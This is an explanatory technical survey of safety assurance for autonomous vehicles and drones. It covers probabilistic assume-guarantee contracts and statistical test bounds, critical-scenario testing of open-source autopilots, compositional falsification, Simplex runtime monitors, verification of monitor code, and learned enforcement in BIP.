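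$$\mathbb{P}\bigl[\,p \le \mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T} \models C)\,\bigr] \ge c.$$

The inner probability is the chance that a random run of the car goes well. The outer probability accounts for the random sampling of test runs. If many teams repeated the same tests with new random samples, at least a share $c$ of them would get a correct bound.

A proof gives $p = 1$ with full confidence. ScenicProver translates the component and its contract into the language of the Lean 4 theorem prover, which checks the user's proof. The translation covers only loop-free code built from arithmetic and functions such as minimum, maximum and rounding, so it can handle a median or a safety filter but not a neural network.

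A simulation test runs the system $n$ times and counts the $k$ runs that satisfy the contract. The bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the lowest success probability at which the chance of $k$ or more passes is at least $1 - c$. ScenicProver fixes $n$ before the test starts, because stopping whenever the count looked good would make the bound too high.

The user can also assume a contract, with a stated $p$ and $c$, based on evidence such as a data sheet or a brake test done elsewhere. ScenicProver cannot check the assumption, but records it in its output, a tree that shows which proofs, tests and assumptions each result depends on.

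### How the operators combine contracts

ScenicProver has five operators on contracts, each with a rule for the bounds. In the table, $w$ is the probability that $A_1$ holds.

| Operator | Assumption of the result | Guarantee of the result | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | $A_2$, which must imply $A_1$ | $G_2$, which must follow from the first contract | $p_1$ |
| Composition | both assumptions, less what one component guarantees to the other | both contracts hold | $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ |
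| Conjunction | $A_1$ or $A_2$ | each guarantee whenever its own assumption holds | $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ |
| Strong merge | $A_1$ and $A_2$ | $G_1$ and $G_2$ | $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ |
| Weak merge | $A_1$ or $A_2$ | $G_1$ or $G_2$ | $w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2$ |

Composition combines contracts of different components, while conjunction and the two merges combine contracts of the same component. Refinement replaces a contract with a weaker one, which needs no further evidence because every run that satisfies the stronger contract also satisfies the weaker one.

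The expression $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ comes from adding up failures. If the first contract fails in at most $1 - p_1$ of the runs and the second in at most $1 - p_2$, then at least one of them fails in at most $(1-p_1) + (1-p_2)$ of the runs. The failures can be related in any way at all. For ten components at 99% each, the rule gives

$$1 - 10 \times 0.01 = 90\%.$$

If the ten fail independently, the true figure is 90.4%, and the rule underestimates it only slightly. If they all fail on the same runs, for example because of a snowstorm, the true figure is 99%, and the rule underestimates it by a lot. An engineer who needs 99% for the whole system has to show 99.9% for each of the ten. Confidence also falls, because the rules multiply the confidences. Ten pieces of evidence, each at 99.9% confidence, give 99.0% overall.

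ScenicProver introduces weak merge for dividing a contract by situation. Suppose half of all runs are in sunshine, where perception is accurate with probability 99%, and half are in rain, where it is accurate with probability 95%. The merged contract then holds with probability 97%. It guarantees only that one of the two original guarantees holds, which is enough here because both are the same statement about accuracy. If the sunshine contract guaranteed an accurate distance and the rain contract an accurate speed, the merged contract would allow either one to be wrong at any time.

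### Pacti and earlier probabilistic contracts

For most of the formula work ScenicProver calls on Pacti, a tool for computing with contracts. The exact assumption of a composed contract is

$$(A_1 \wedge A_2) \vee (A_1 \wedge \neg G_1) \vee (A_2 \wedge \neg G_2).$$

The last two parts cover cases in which a component's assumptions held but it still broke its guarantee. They make the formula exact, but few people want to read them in a specification, and the formulas become unmanageable after a few compositions. In *Pacti*, Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) propose returning a slightly weaker contract that mentions only the inputs and outputs of the combined system. This is sound because a system that meets a strict contract also meets a looser one.

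In a small Pacti example, one component accepts inputs of up to 2 and never outputs more than it receives. It feeds a second component that accepts inputs of up to 1 and has the same guarantee. Pacti's contract for the pair leaves out the signal between them. It assumes that the input to the first component is at most 1 and guarantees that the final output is no larger than that input.

Pacti can also work backwards. Given a contract for the whole and contracts for the parts that already exist, the *quotient* operator finds a contract for the missing part. Incer and colleagues apply it to a car that must stop for pedestrians at a crosswalk $d$ metres away. The system must behave correctly with probability at least $0.99(1 - 0.1d)$ when there is a pedestrian. The controller achieves at least $1.58\,r - 0.622$, where $r$ is the share of pedestrians the detector recognises. Solving for $r$ gives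 the detector's requirement:

$$r \ge 1.02 - 0.063\,d, \qquad r \ge 0.6.$$

The detector must recognise about 96% of pedestrians at 1 m and about 71% at 5 m. Its developers can check this on a labelled test set without knowing anything about the controller. The numbers are only illustrative. The probability required by the system contract at 10 m is zero, which no regulator would accept.

So far Pacti handles only linear inequalities. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) applies it to aerospace designs under the same restriction. Pacti also rejects feedback between two components if each one's assumptions depend on the other's outputs. Abadi and Lamport's contracts handle this circular case by reasoning one time step at a time.

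Probabilistic contracts predate both tools. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, let some inputs be random and others unconstrained, and showed that engineers could then analyse reliability module by module. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* uses Markov chains and an explicit interaction model, much as BIP separates interactions from behaviour. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) writes the contracts in a temporal logic for random signals. Hampus and Nyberg's *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* is probably the most general version. It allows continuous time and states, and they also illustrate it with emergency braking.

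Vin and colleagues regard recent work in this line as mainly theory, without methods for checking whether a contract holds. In 2023, *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* still listed it as an open question whether engineers can soundly extend testing from plain properties to contracts. ScenicProver gives an answer for one fixed distribution of runs.

### The braking car

The top-level contract in the case study requires the gap to stay above 5 m throughout the run. It assumes that the following car starts from rest with enough space in front, and that neither car moves more than 5.4 m per time step. It also assumes that the leading car's speed never drops by more than 0.9 m per step in a single time step, which is the following car's maximum braking rate. If the leading car brakes harder than this, the contract no longer guarantees the gap.

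The 5 m gap depends on contracts for perception, control and braking. The perception contract limits the error to 0.1 m, and the braking contract states that full braking reduces the speed by 0.9 m per step or brings the car to rest. The researchers proved the control contract in Lean, assumed that the speedometer is exact, and assumed that the braking contract holds with 99% probability, at 99.9% confidence. They also had to prove in Lean that the contracts together imply the 5 m gap, because the proof involves products of variables and rounding, which Pacti's linear inequalities cannot express.

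A proof establishes the perception contract for clear weather and a leading car at least 1.8 m wide, when both the radar and the laser are within their makers' specifications. Tests cover all other conditions. The proof applies to about 35% of the scenes. The weather and the width of the leading car stay fixed during a run, so ScenicProver can check them in the opening scene and count the run as a pass without simulating it. If snow could start halfway through, the tool would have to simulate the run to find out whether the proof applied.

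For comparison, the researchers also tested perception in all conditions. Each analysis had eight hours of computing time.

| | Tests in all conditions | Tests only outside the specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Valid simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs credited without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Share of passes | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Bound for perception, 99.9% confidence | 92.55% | 95.59% |
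| Bound for the car, 99.8% confidence | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row is one percentage point below the row above it because the figure assumed for the brakes is 99%. For the same reason, no amount of testing could raise the bound for this car above 99%.

In the published output, the left column combines a test of perception with the same proofs and the same assumption about the brakes as the right column, although Vin and colleagues describe it as testing the system as a monolith. A test of the whole car would count the runs in which the gap shrank to 5 m. A single reading that is off by 20 cm violates the perception contract but rarely brings the car too close, so a direct test could well have produced a higher bound than either column.

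A more serious problem is that the two columns' estimates differ by 2.5 points. Both estimate the probability that perception stays accurate in a random run of the same scenario, and with thousands of runs on each side, chance does not explain the difference. If runs within the sensor specifications never failed, the failure rate in the right column implies about 128 failures in the left one, but there were 220. Perhaps the simulated radar or laser sometimes broke the guarantee that the analysis assumed for it. In that case, the 1,876 credited passes include failures and the bound of 94.59% is wrong for the simulated car. Or perhaps the two tests differed in some way that the output does not record.

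In either case, the three-point gain is a poor measure of the method. If the true pass rate is 96.43%, 3,594 test runs across all conditions would have given a perception bound of about 95.4%. The credited runs would then have added about 0.2 points.

### The drone

The revised paper's other, cleaner case study is a drone that must stay more than 1 m from a wall and from the floor. The drone makes two estimates of its position, one from satellite navigation and one from a camera and motion sensors, and uses whichever puts it closer to the obstacle. A *governor* then limits how fast it may approach. Towards the wall, the limit in metres per second is the estimated distance in metres minus 3.2, up to a maximum of 2. At an estimated distance of 4 m, for example, the drone may approach the wall at up to 0.8 m/s.

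The contract also requires progress while the drone is at least 5.5 m from the wall. The threshold is 5.5 m because the speed limit reaches its maximum at an estimated distance of 5.2 m, and the estimate may be 0.3 m too low.

The supplier assumptions hold when satellite reception is good and the wind is within stated limits, such as 6 m/s horizontally for the camera-based estimate. This covers 53% of the scenes. No run failed in either analysis:

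| | Simulated | Credited | Bound, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole drone tested | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Proofs, assumptions and tests | 1,738 | 1,980 | 99.81% |

Here the baseline is a test of the whole system. About the same number of simulations counted as twice as many runs of the whole system, so the upper bound on the failure probability fell from 0.39% to 0.19%.

### Proofs written by an AI tool

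The researchers wrote the Lean proofs for the braking car by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, a case study they rate as similar in complexity, they used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, which produced the proofs in a few minutes. The comparison was not controlled, since the team had presumably learned from the first set of proofs, but practice alone cannot explain a drop from long manual work to minutes.

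Users can safely have the AI tool write proofs without trusting it. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts, so the tool cannot substitute an easier theorem. Lean then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, in which case the user loses a few minutes.

Lean does not check whether the statement is the one the engineer meant. The published contract for the median filter is a good illustration. The median of three readings is the smallest of the three pairwise maxima:

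$$\min\bigl(\max(d_1,d_2),\ \max(d_1,d_3),\ \max(d_2,d_3)\bigr).$$

As printed, the contract contains $\max(d_1,d_2)$ twice and omits $\max(d_1,d_3)$. With readings of 40, 60 and 39.8 m, the printed formula gives 60 m, whereas the median is 40 m. This may be a typo in the appendix. But if the code contained the same error, Lean would correctly confirm that the code and contract match. The proof that perception is accurate within the specifications would also succeed, provided the first two readings come from the radar and the laser, because the printed formula is still accurate whenever both of those readings are accurate.

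Writing the contracts is harder to delegate. Xu et al. (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, asked language models to write verified programs made of several functions whose specifications had to fit together. On programs built as chains of functions, the best model succeeded on only 2% of tasks within eight attempts, and fragile specifications were one of the main causes of failure. Those models are no longer current, and newer ones probably do much better. Even with better models, a proof checker protects users from bad proofs much more than from contracts that are too weak.

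### Objections to the bounds

Vin and colleagues assume that the pieces of evidence come from independent procedures. This assumption makes very little statistical difference. Without it, we add the chances of a misleading sample rather than multiply the confidence levels, but two pieces of evidence at 99.9% give a combined confidence of about 99.8% either way. Shared mistakes are the main danger. If two tests use the same simulator and it renders snow too thinly, both results are too favourable, and the confidence figure does not reflect this.

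The braking analysis treats the supplier guarantees for the radar and the laser as certain, but assigns 99% to the brakes. If each sensor's guarantee held in only 99% of the runs within its specification, the bound for the proved part would be 98%, and the bound for perception would fall by about 0.7 points. Runs could also no longer be credited without simulating them, because that shortcut requires one of the two contracts to hold for certain.

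The braking experiment simulates the camera by adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to the true distance, without using a neural network. The noise is drawn afresh at each step, so it leaves out the persistent errors of real networks. ScenicProver would accept a real network with rendered images, because it treats the component as a black box, but each run would take longer and fewer would fit in the eight hours.

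Each bound covers one finite run, whose length the Scenic program sets. For the drone, a failure probability of 0.19% per flight is compatible with a 17% chance of at least one violation in a hundred flights. By contrast, the proof by Daggitt and colleagues for the antibiotic device covers any number of doses. Vin and colleagues leave guarantees over unlimited time to future work. They also leave the sim-to-real gap to future work, so their bounds are sound only for the simulated system.

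With proofs, engineers need to recheck only the components that have changed, because a proof holds for every run. But a tested bound applies only to the distribution $\mathcal{T}$, which depends partly on the whole car. If a new control program follows the leading car more closely, the camera operates at shorter distances, and its old pass rate may no longer apply even though the camera itself has not changed. Engineers could avoid this by testing perception on a range of situations wide enough for any controller they might install, but that takes more tests, and the result depends on how they weight the situations.

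Zheng and colleagues, writing almost a year after ScenicProver first appeared, still list the composition of evidence among the open research challenges.

### What testing alone can show

The drone results follow a simple formula. If a system fails with probability $e$ per trial, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-e)^n$. For 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below $e$, this chance must be at most 0.001, so

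$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln(1-e)} \;\approx\; \frac{6.9}{e}.$$

With 1,752 flights and no failure, $e$ is 0.39%. At 95% confidence the constant is 3.0 instead of 6.9.

Sifakis requires safety-critical systems to have a failure rate of at most $10^{-8}$ per hour. Showing this with 99.9% confidence by testing alone would take about 690 million hours without a failure, which is about 79,000 years for one car or 79 years for a thousand cars running nonstop. A single failure would raise the total to about 920 million hours, and strictly speaking, testing must start again after a change to the software.

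*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, does the same calculation for road deaths. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites the report's finding that a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion about statistical testing of life-critical software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

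Ten thousand simulators running at ten times real speed could simulate 690 million hours of driving in under ten months. But the resulting failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour would apply to the road only if the simulator were wrong about fewer than one dangerous event in a hundred million hours, which no one can establish without a comparable amount of real driving.

If a proof covers a share $s$ of the runs, the number of simulations needed falls by that share, to about $6.9\,(1-s)/e$. The drone's proof covers 53% of the runs, which roughly halves the number of simulations. A proof would have to cover all but a millionth of the runs to reduce 690 million hours to 690.

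Any assumption in that proof would also need a failure rate below $10^{-8}$ per hour, so the radar's maker would face the same counting problem. Redundant sensors could help, since two devices that each fail once in 10,000 hours would rarely fail in the same hour if their failures were independent. Multiplying the two rates is valid only under that assumption. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption behind fault-tolerant software, in which separately written versions of a program back each other up, and they conclude that statistical methods are infeasible there too. The assumption is doubtful for the braking car, because snow that obstructs the laser also falls in front of the camera.

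## Whole-system simulation tests and monitoring in operation

That calculation of 690 million failure-free hours assumes that driving situations are drawn at random, and most such situations are easy. Engineers can find faults in far fewer runs if they choose the situations in which the complete system is most likely to fail. A single failed run shows that the simulated system is unsafe. Even if every run passes, the system is not proven safe, because it could still fail in situations nobody tried. To handle those situations, engineers can add monitors that watch the system in operation and intervene.

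### Testing at the last moment to stop

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched for situations that are difficult for four open-source autopilots: Apollo 8.0, Autoware.universe 1.0, and the ones included with the simulators Carla 0.9.15 and LGSVL 2021.3. They started from Bozga and Sifakis's driving theory, in which a car approaches a junction cautiously and then commits to going through. The hardest moment is the last one at which the car can still either proceed cautiously or commit.

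Suppose the test car is about to merge onto a main road with speed limit $V$. Its distance from the merging point is exactly its braking distance. If it commits, it accelerates and reaches the merging point after time $t$ at speed $v'$. The arriving car's distance $x_a$ must satisfy the same condition as at a yield-sign crossing, and the test car also needs enough free road $x_f$ beyond the merging point to stop:

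$$V t + B(V) \le x_a, \qquad B(v') \le x_f.$$

The situation is critical when both sides are equal. Apollo at 10 m/s needs 17.3 m to stop. If it accelerates instead, it covers that distance in about 1.6 s. With a speed limit of 80 km/h, an arriving car travels 35.6 m in that time and needs another 59.5 m to brake, so the critical distance is 95.1 m. The critical length of free road is 21.8 m.

The team worked out braking and acceleration separately for each autopilot, so that each car should have a safe solution in every test it takes. They then varied both distances between 0 and 320 m, first in steps of 40 m and then in smaller steps wherever the car switched from waiting to going. They ran Apollo, Autoware and the Carla autopilot in Carla, and LGSVL in RvADS, an existing test framework.

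| Situation | Tests | Accidents | Rule violations | Software failures | Car stuck across the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging at a yield sign | 4,687 | 781 | – | – | – |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 403 | – | 667 | 212 |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 221 | 1,598 | – | – |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 0 | 80 | – | – |

Of the 14,506 tests, 3,962 (27%) ended in a defect. Because the team deliberately searched for defects, this share is not an estimate of how often the autopilots fail on the road.

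A system can also drive poorly and still have a low defect count. Autoware had no defects in 381 lane-change tests because it never changed lanes. LGSVL failed all 53 of its traffic-light tests, mostly by stopping inside the junction.

Apollo had the fewest merging accidents, eight in 1,002 tests. All eight happened when it started from rest with the arriving car 90 m away and at least 90 m of free road ahead. It waited when the arriving car was 85 m away and merged safely when the car was 95 m away. Random simulation could easily miss such a narrow range.

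### What the failures mean for part-by-part proofs

In the Carla tests, software passed the exact positions of all vehicles from the simulator to Apollo and Autoware. The assumption of correct perception therefore held, but these autopilots still crashed. The crashes show that the autopilots' policies are not safe, so the theorem that cars with safe policies never collide does not apply to them.

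The results also cast doubt on the driving theory's assumption that braking distance depends only on speed. Apollo needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, and 20.4 m of that remain when it has slowed to 15 m/s. If it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 m, because its braking force builds up gradually. A proof that requires the braking distance to fit within the free space at every step would therefore fail partway through a safe stop. Including the current braking force in the car's state fixes this. Of the four autopilots, only LGSVL has a braking distance that depends only on speed.

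Another assumption, that a car which passes a critical test also passes every easier one, was supposed to keep the number of tests manageable. Apollo's accidents violate this assumption. With the arriving car at 90 m, Apollo merged safely when it had 5 to 30 m of free road but crashed when it had 90 m or more. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call the assumed property rationality. They add a second property, determinacy, which means that a car able to complete a manoeuvre from one state can also complete it from every intermediate state. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested lack these properties. For such a car, passing a test is weak evidence of how it will behave even in neighbouring situations.

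Li and colleagues had to remove some variation before they could repeat their 2024 tests. They switched off Apollo's multithreading and changed the order in which Autoware runs its modules, so the software they tested differs slightly from the software people download. Tests on software changed in this way are likely to miss timing faults. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, describes how perception, localisation and control can each be correct and still assign different times to the same state of the world. At 20 m/s, a clock offset of 50 milliseconds shifts an obstacle's estimated position by 1 m. Simulation tends to hide such mismatches because its timing is usually cleaner than a vehicle's.

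The four autopilots are open-source versions from several years ago, and commercial ones may be much better. The researchers acknowledge this objection but reply that their results match what people observe on real roads. The same team extended the method to end-to-end systems in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025).

### Compositional falsification

Li and colleagues derived their tests from equations of motion, which cannot predict when a camera network will fail. Compositional falsification, the method that Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia presented in 2017 and extended in 2019, looks for network errors that matter to the whole system:

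1. Simulate the system with a perfect network in place of the real one, then with a network that is always wrong. The starting conditions that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second are those in which the real network decides the outcome.
2. Search the real network for errors on images of those conditions. The search varies a few features, such as the other car's position and the brightness, instead of millions of pixels.
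3. Put the errors into the closed loop and simulate again, to find out whether they really cause a violation.

A camera-only version of the braking car, driving at 20 m/s, needs 33.3 m to stop. If a stationary car first appears 30 m ahead, the braking car crashes even with a perfect network. If the car in front is pulling away, there is no crash even if the network detects nothing. The search can ignore both cases and concentrate on obstacles that first appear at, say, 60 m.

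Some of the network's errors in those cases are more serious than others. The system takes ten images a second and should start braking at 40 m, so an error at 55 m has no effect. If the network misses the obstacle at 40, 38 and 36 m, the car brakes at 34 m and stops just in time. If the network also misses the obstacle at 34 m, the car brakes at 32 m and hits it at 4 m/s. The last step of the method is necessary because the network can misread four separate images without misreading four in a row.

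A violation found this way shows that the simulated system as a whole is unsafe, and it usually gives the developers images for retraining. If the search finds no violation, the network may still fail on a feature that nobody varied, such as a ladder on the roof of the car in front.

The toolkit VERIFAI later made this kind of search available for other systems. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in *MoDitector* that most tests treat a driving system as a black box and report a collision without identifying the module that caused it. They therefore direct the search at individual modules. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) addresses systems with neural-network controllers. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) makes simulation testing more practical by providing one interface to 12 driving systems and running many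 simulations in parallel.

A search can also miss failures that a more exhaustive analysis finds. In *QuantiVA* (2025), Li, Qin and colleagues divided simulated traffic scenarios for the learned driving system Interfuser into regions and verified them. They certified five scenarios as safe and found three discrepancies in Interfuser's behaviour that safety testing can hardly detect.

### Simplex and when to switch

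Neither tests nor proofs cover everything an autonomous controller may do, so engineers often add a simpler backup controller. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, an unverified controller runs the system in normal operation. A monitor switches control to a verified controller before the system leaves the region from which the verified controller can keep it safe.

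The critical question is how early to switch. Suppose the car drives at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$. The monitor takes a measurement every $T$ seconds, and braking takes effect $\tau$ seconds after a measurement. If the monitor leaves the unverified controller in charge now, its next chance comes $T$ seconds later, and the brakes respond $\tau$ seconds after that. For the whole time $D = T + \tau$, the unverified controller may do the worst thing possible, which is to accelerate at the maximum rate $a$. The car then covers $vD + aD^2/2$ and reaches speed $v + aD$, from which the verified controller brakes at $b$. The monitor may therefore wait only if

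$$d \;>\; vD + \frac{aD^2}{2} + \frac{(v + aD)^2}{2b}.$$

With $v = 20$ m/s, $a = 2.5$ m/s², $b = 6$ m/s², $T = 0.1$ s and $\tau = 0.2$ s, the monitor has to switch at 42.0 m. Without any delay, 33.3 m would be enough. If $\tau$ is 0.5 s, the distance rises to 51.0 m. Any error in the measured distance must be added to these distances.

For other systems, the same condition requires every state reachable within the delay to lie in a *recoverable set*, in which the verified reserve controller can keep the system forever. The proof under this scheme covers the monitor, the reserve controller and the limits of the machine, but not the learned controller.

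### Why several monitors can fail together

Suppose a second monitor limits the car's braking to 3 m/s² to protect it from a lorry following closely behind. At 42 m from the obstacle, the first monitor requires braking at close to 6 m/s². Each monitor has a safe action, but no action satisfies both. With braking limited to 3 m/s², the formula gives a switching distance of 78 m, so the first monitor reacts 36 m too late.

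Being in both recoverable sets, $R_1$ and $R_2$, is therefore not enough. The engineer has to find a set inside $R_1 \cap R_2$ where at least one action always keeps the system in that set, and then recalculate the switching times. Giving one monitor priority determines which command the car executes, but the other monitor's guarantee no longer holds.

Conflicts can be less direct. The proof for a collision monitor may assume that the brakes and steering have power, but a battery monitor may cut that power to prevent a fire. Each reserve controller is correct when the rest of the system works normally, but not necessarily when the other one intervenes. For similar reasons, a safety rule on the Dala rover led to deadlocks, and so did the first repair to it.

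### Letting the two layers help each other

The monitor in Simplex also has to see the danger. Perception Simplex, the predecessor of *Synergistic Simplex*, uses a geometric method on laser measurements that provably detects an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge kx + b_0,$$

where $k$ and $b_0$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Low obstacles are guaranteed to show up only when they are close, and this limits the speed. For illustration, take $k = 0.01$ and $b_0 = 0.2$ m, with the same delays and braking as before. An object 70 cm high is detectable within 50 m, which allows about 22 m/s. For one 40 cm high, the range is 20 m and the car may drive at only 13 m/s. A monitor protects only against what it can sense in time, however good its reserve controller is.

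Perception Simplex can only trigger a full stop, and it does so even for an obstacle in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* reduces these unnecessary stops with two links between the learned layer and the safety layer.

One link is the replanning already described, in which the safety layer accepts the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. The proof is short because the car either carries out an action that passed the check or brakes.

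The other link is more unusual because the safety layer relies on unverified information, which safety standards normally forbid. The safety layer uses the learned layer's lane detection to determine whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. It brakes for obstacles there, only releases the throttle for those in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those further away. The paper permits this for functions that neither feed the obstacle detector nor depend on it. If a function that feeds the detector also fed the safety layer, one fault could cause errors in both.

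The researchers tested the design by replaying commands recorded on an empty road, as if the learned layer had missed the obstacle. Each row shows ten runs per experiment in CARLA.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
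| *Synergistic Simplex*, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The car never finished the route under either safety design if there was an obstacle in its own lane, because a run ended when the car stopped. In the separate nuPlan tests of the replanning link, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. No experiment used both links in one car.

The weak point is the lane detector. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error causes a failure directly, $f_2$ the same for an obstacle error, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. If both detectors are wrong, the probabilities of failure are

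$$f_1 \;\le\; f_1 + f_2f_3(1-f_1) \;\le\; f_1 + f_2(1-f_1)$$

for Perception Simplex, *Synergistic Simplex* and the learned driver alone. If all three numbers are 0.5, the results are 50%, 62.5% and 75%.

The paper correctly excludes double errors from both designs' guarantees, but it slightly understates the risk, because both detectors here belong to one learned model and use the same camera and laser data. Low sun could make the model miss a parked car and misplace the lane marking beside it. Perception Simplex would brake for that car, but *Synergistic Simplex* might only release the throttle.

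The guarantees also assume stationary obstacles, working sensors and a speed below the safe limit. The laser in the experiments measured only twice a second. At that interval ($T = 0.5$ s), the switching distance in the earlier example grows from 42 m to 54 m.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

The monitors described so far detect danger. A monitor can also check whether the conditions of a proof still hold, as Ferrando, Dennis and Fisher proposed for environment models. An alarm then means that the proof's guarantee no longer applies, and it may come long before any harm or too late to prevent it.

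The antibiotic device is a favourable case for monitoring because the monitor has hours to act and a harmless action available. The device's proof assumes that the patient's body eliminates the drug at a certain rate. If a blood measurement between doses shows that the concentration is falling more slowly than predicted, the device can withhold the next dose.

The proof for the two cars driving 10 m apart at 20 m/s assumed that the leader brakes at 6 m/s² at most. A monitor can measure the leader's braking, but it can detect a violation only once the leader is already braking too hard, for example at 9 m/s². Even if the alarm cut the follower's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.2 s, the follower would need 37.3 m to stop and have only 32.2 m. The engineer has to either monitor for an earlier sign, such as a type of vehicle that can brake that hard, or drop the assumption and require a longer gap.

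A monitor cannot check some assumptions directly. For example, a guarantee that the camera's error is at most 0.5 m refers to the true distance, which the car does not know. If the radar's error is guaranteed to be at most 0.3 m, a disagreement of more than 0.8 m between the two sensors proves that at least one guarantee is broken. Agreement does not prove that either guarantee holds, since both sensors may be wrong in the same direction.

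The system also needs a way to respond to an alarm, and that response needs its own proof from weaker assumptions. Stopping at the roadside is a natural choice for a car, but it relies on the assumptions that there is a roadside and that the car can find it.

### Checking the monitor's code

A monitor is software, so it can have bugs too. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer describes the monitor as operations on streams of values, and a compiler turns the description into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, which checks the result of each compilation.

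The running example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turning the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 21. In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless stream. The C program stores the last five in an array and overwrites the oldest at each step. CopilotVerifier proves that if the Copilot and C programs correspond before a step, they correspond after it. By induction, they always trigger the same actions with the same values. It also proves that the C program cannot crash, or that it crashes on exactly the same inputs as the Copilot program.

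Verifying the entire compiler would cover every future monitor, but such projects have tended to take several people several years. Scott and colleagues instead used existing tools to check one program at a time, and finished their project in just under a year. They found several bugs in the compiler, including unsafe use of memory. One bug made the C code return 1 as the sign of zero, which Copilot defines as 0.

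Like a Lean proof, CopilotVerifier's proof does not show that the engineer's specification is right. For example, an engineer might reuse the thermostat's average to monitor a car's distance from an obstacle. If the car approaches at 20 m/s and measures the distance ten times a second, the last five readings exceed the current distance by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 m. Their average is 4 m too large, so the monitor reacts 0.2 s late. CopilotVerifier would still correctly confirm that the C code computes this average.

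### Learning to avoid bad states in BIP

The BIP engine offers another place to intervene, because it chooses among the enabled interactions at every step. In 2017, Bou-Ammar, Jaber and Nassar, in *Correctness-by-learning of infinite-state component-based systems*, used reinforcement learning to guide that choice. The user lists the bad states, and the method gives every interaction $a$ in state $q$ a score:

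$$P(q,a) = R(q') + \gamma \max_{a'} P(q',a').$$

Here $q'$ is the next state, $R$ is the reward, which is positive for a correct state and negative for a bad one, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The engine then takes an interaction with the highest score.

The score accounts for more future steps than RE-BIP, an earlier tool that can recover only one step before an error. With rewards of 1 and −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a move that stays among correct states forever scores 10. A move to a correct state whose only successors are bad scores $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ if the run ends at the first bad state. Checking only the next state would not distinguish these moves, because both lead to a correct state.

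For a small finite system, a computer can calculate all the scores, and the engine then avoids bad states wherever possible. For larger systems, a neural network estimates the scores from simulated runs. In tests, robots moved in pairs across a grid with mines, with 10,000 runs for each configuration. The table shows the share of successful runs on a 29 by 29 grid.

| Robots | Without enforcement | Neural network | Exact scores |
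|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 30.1% | 97.8% | too large |
| 8 | 15.1% | 95.6% | too large |

Training took only 3.6 seconds for eight robots, which have about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ combinations of positions, but hundreds of the 10,000 runs still failed. On the dining philosophers problem, the learned engine avoided deadlock throughout 100,000 steps with up to 47 philosophers, while the ordinary engine always deadlocked. This result also comes from testing, and the researchers claim a guarantee only for the finite method.

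The learned engine also has a tolerance setting that can undermine safety. To avoid always repeating the same run, the engine may choose any interaction whose score is within this tolerance of the best score. The philosophers experiment used a tolerance of 5. With the rewards above, the best score is 10, and a move that leads through eight correct states to an unavoidable bad one scores about 5.3, so the engine could choose that move.
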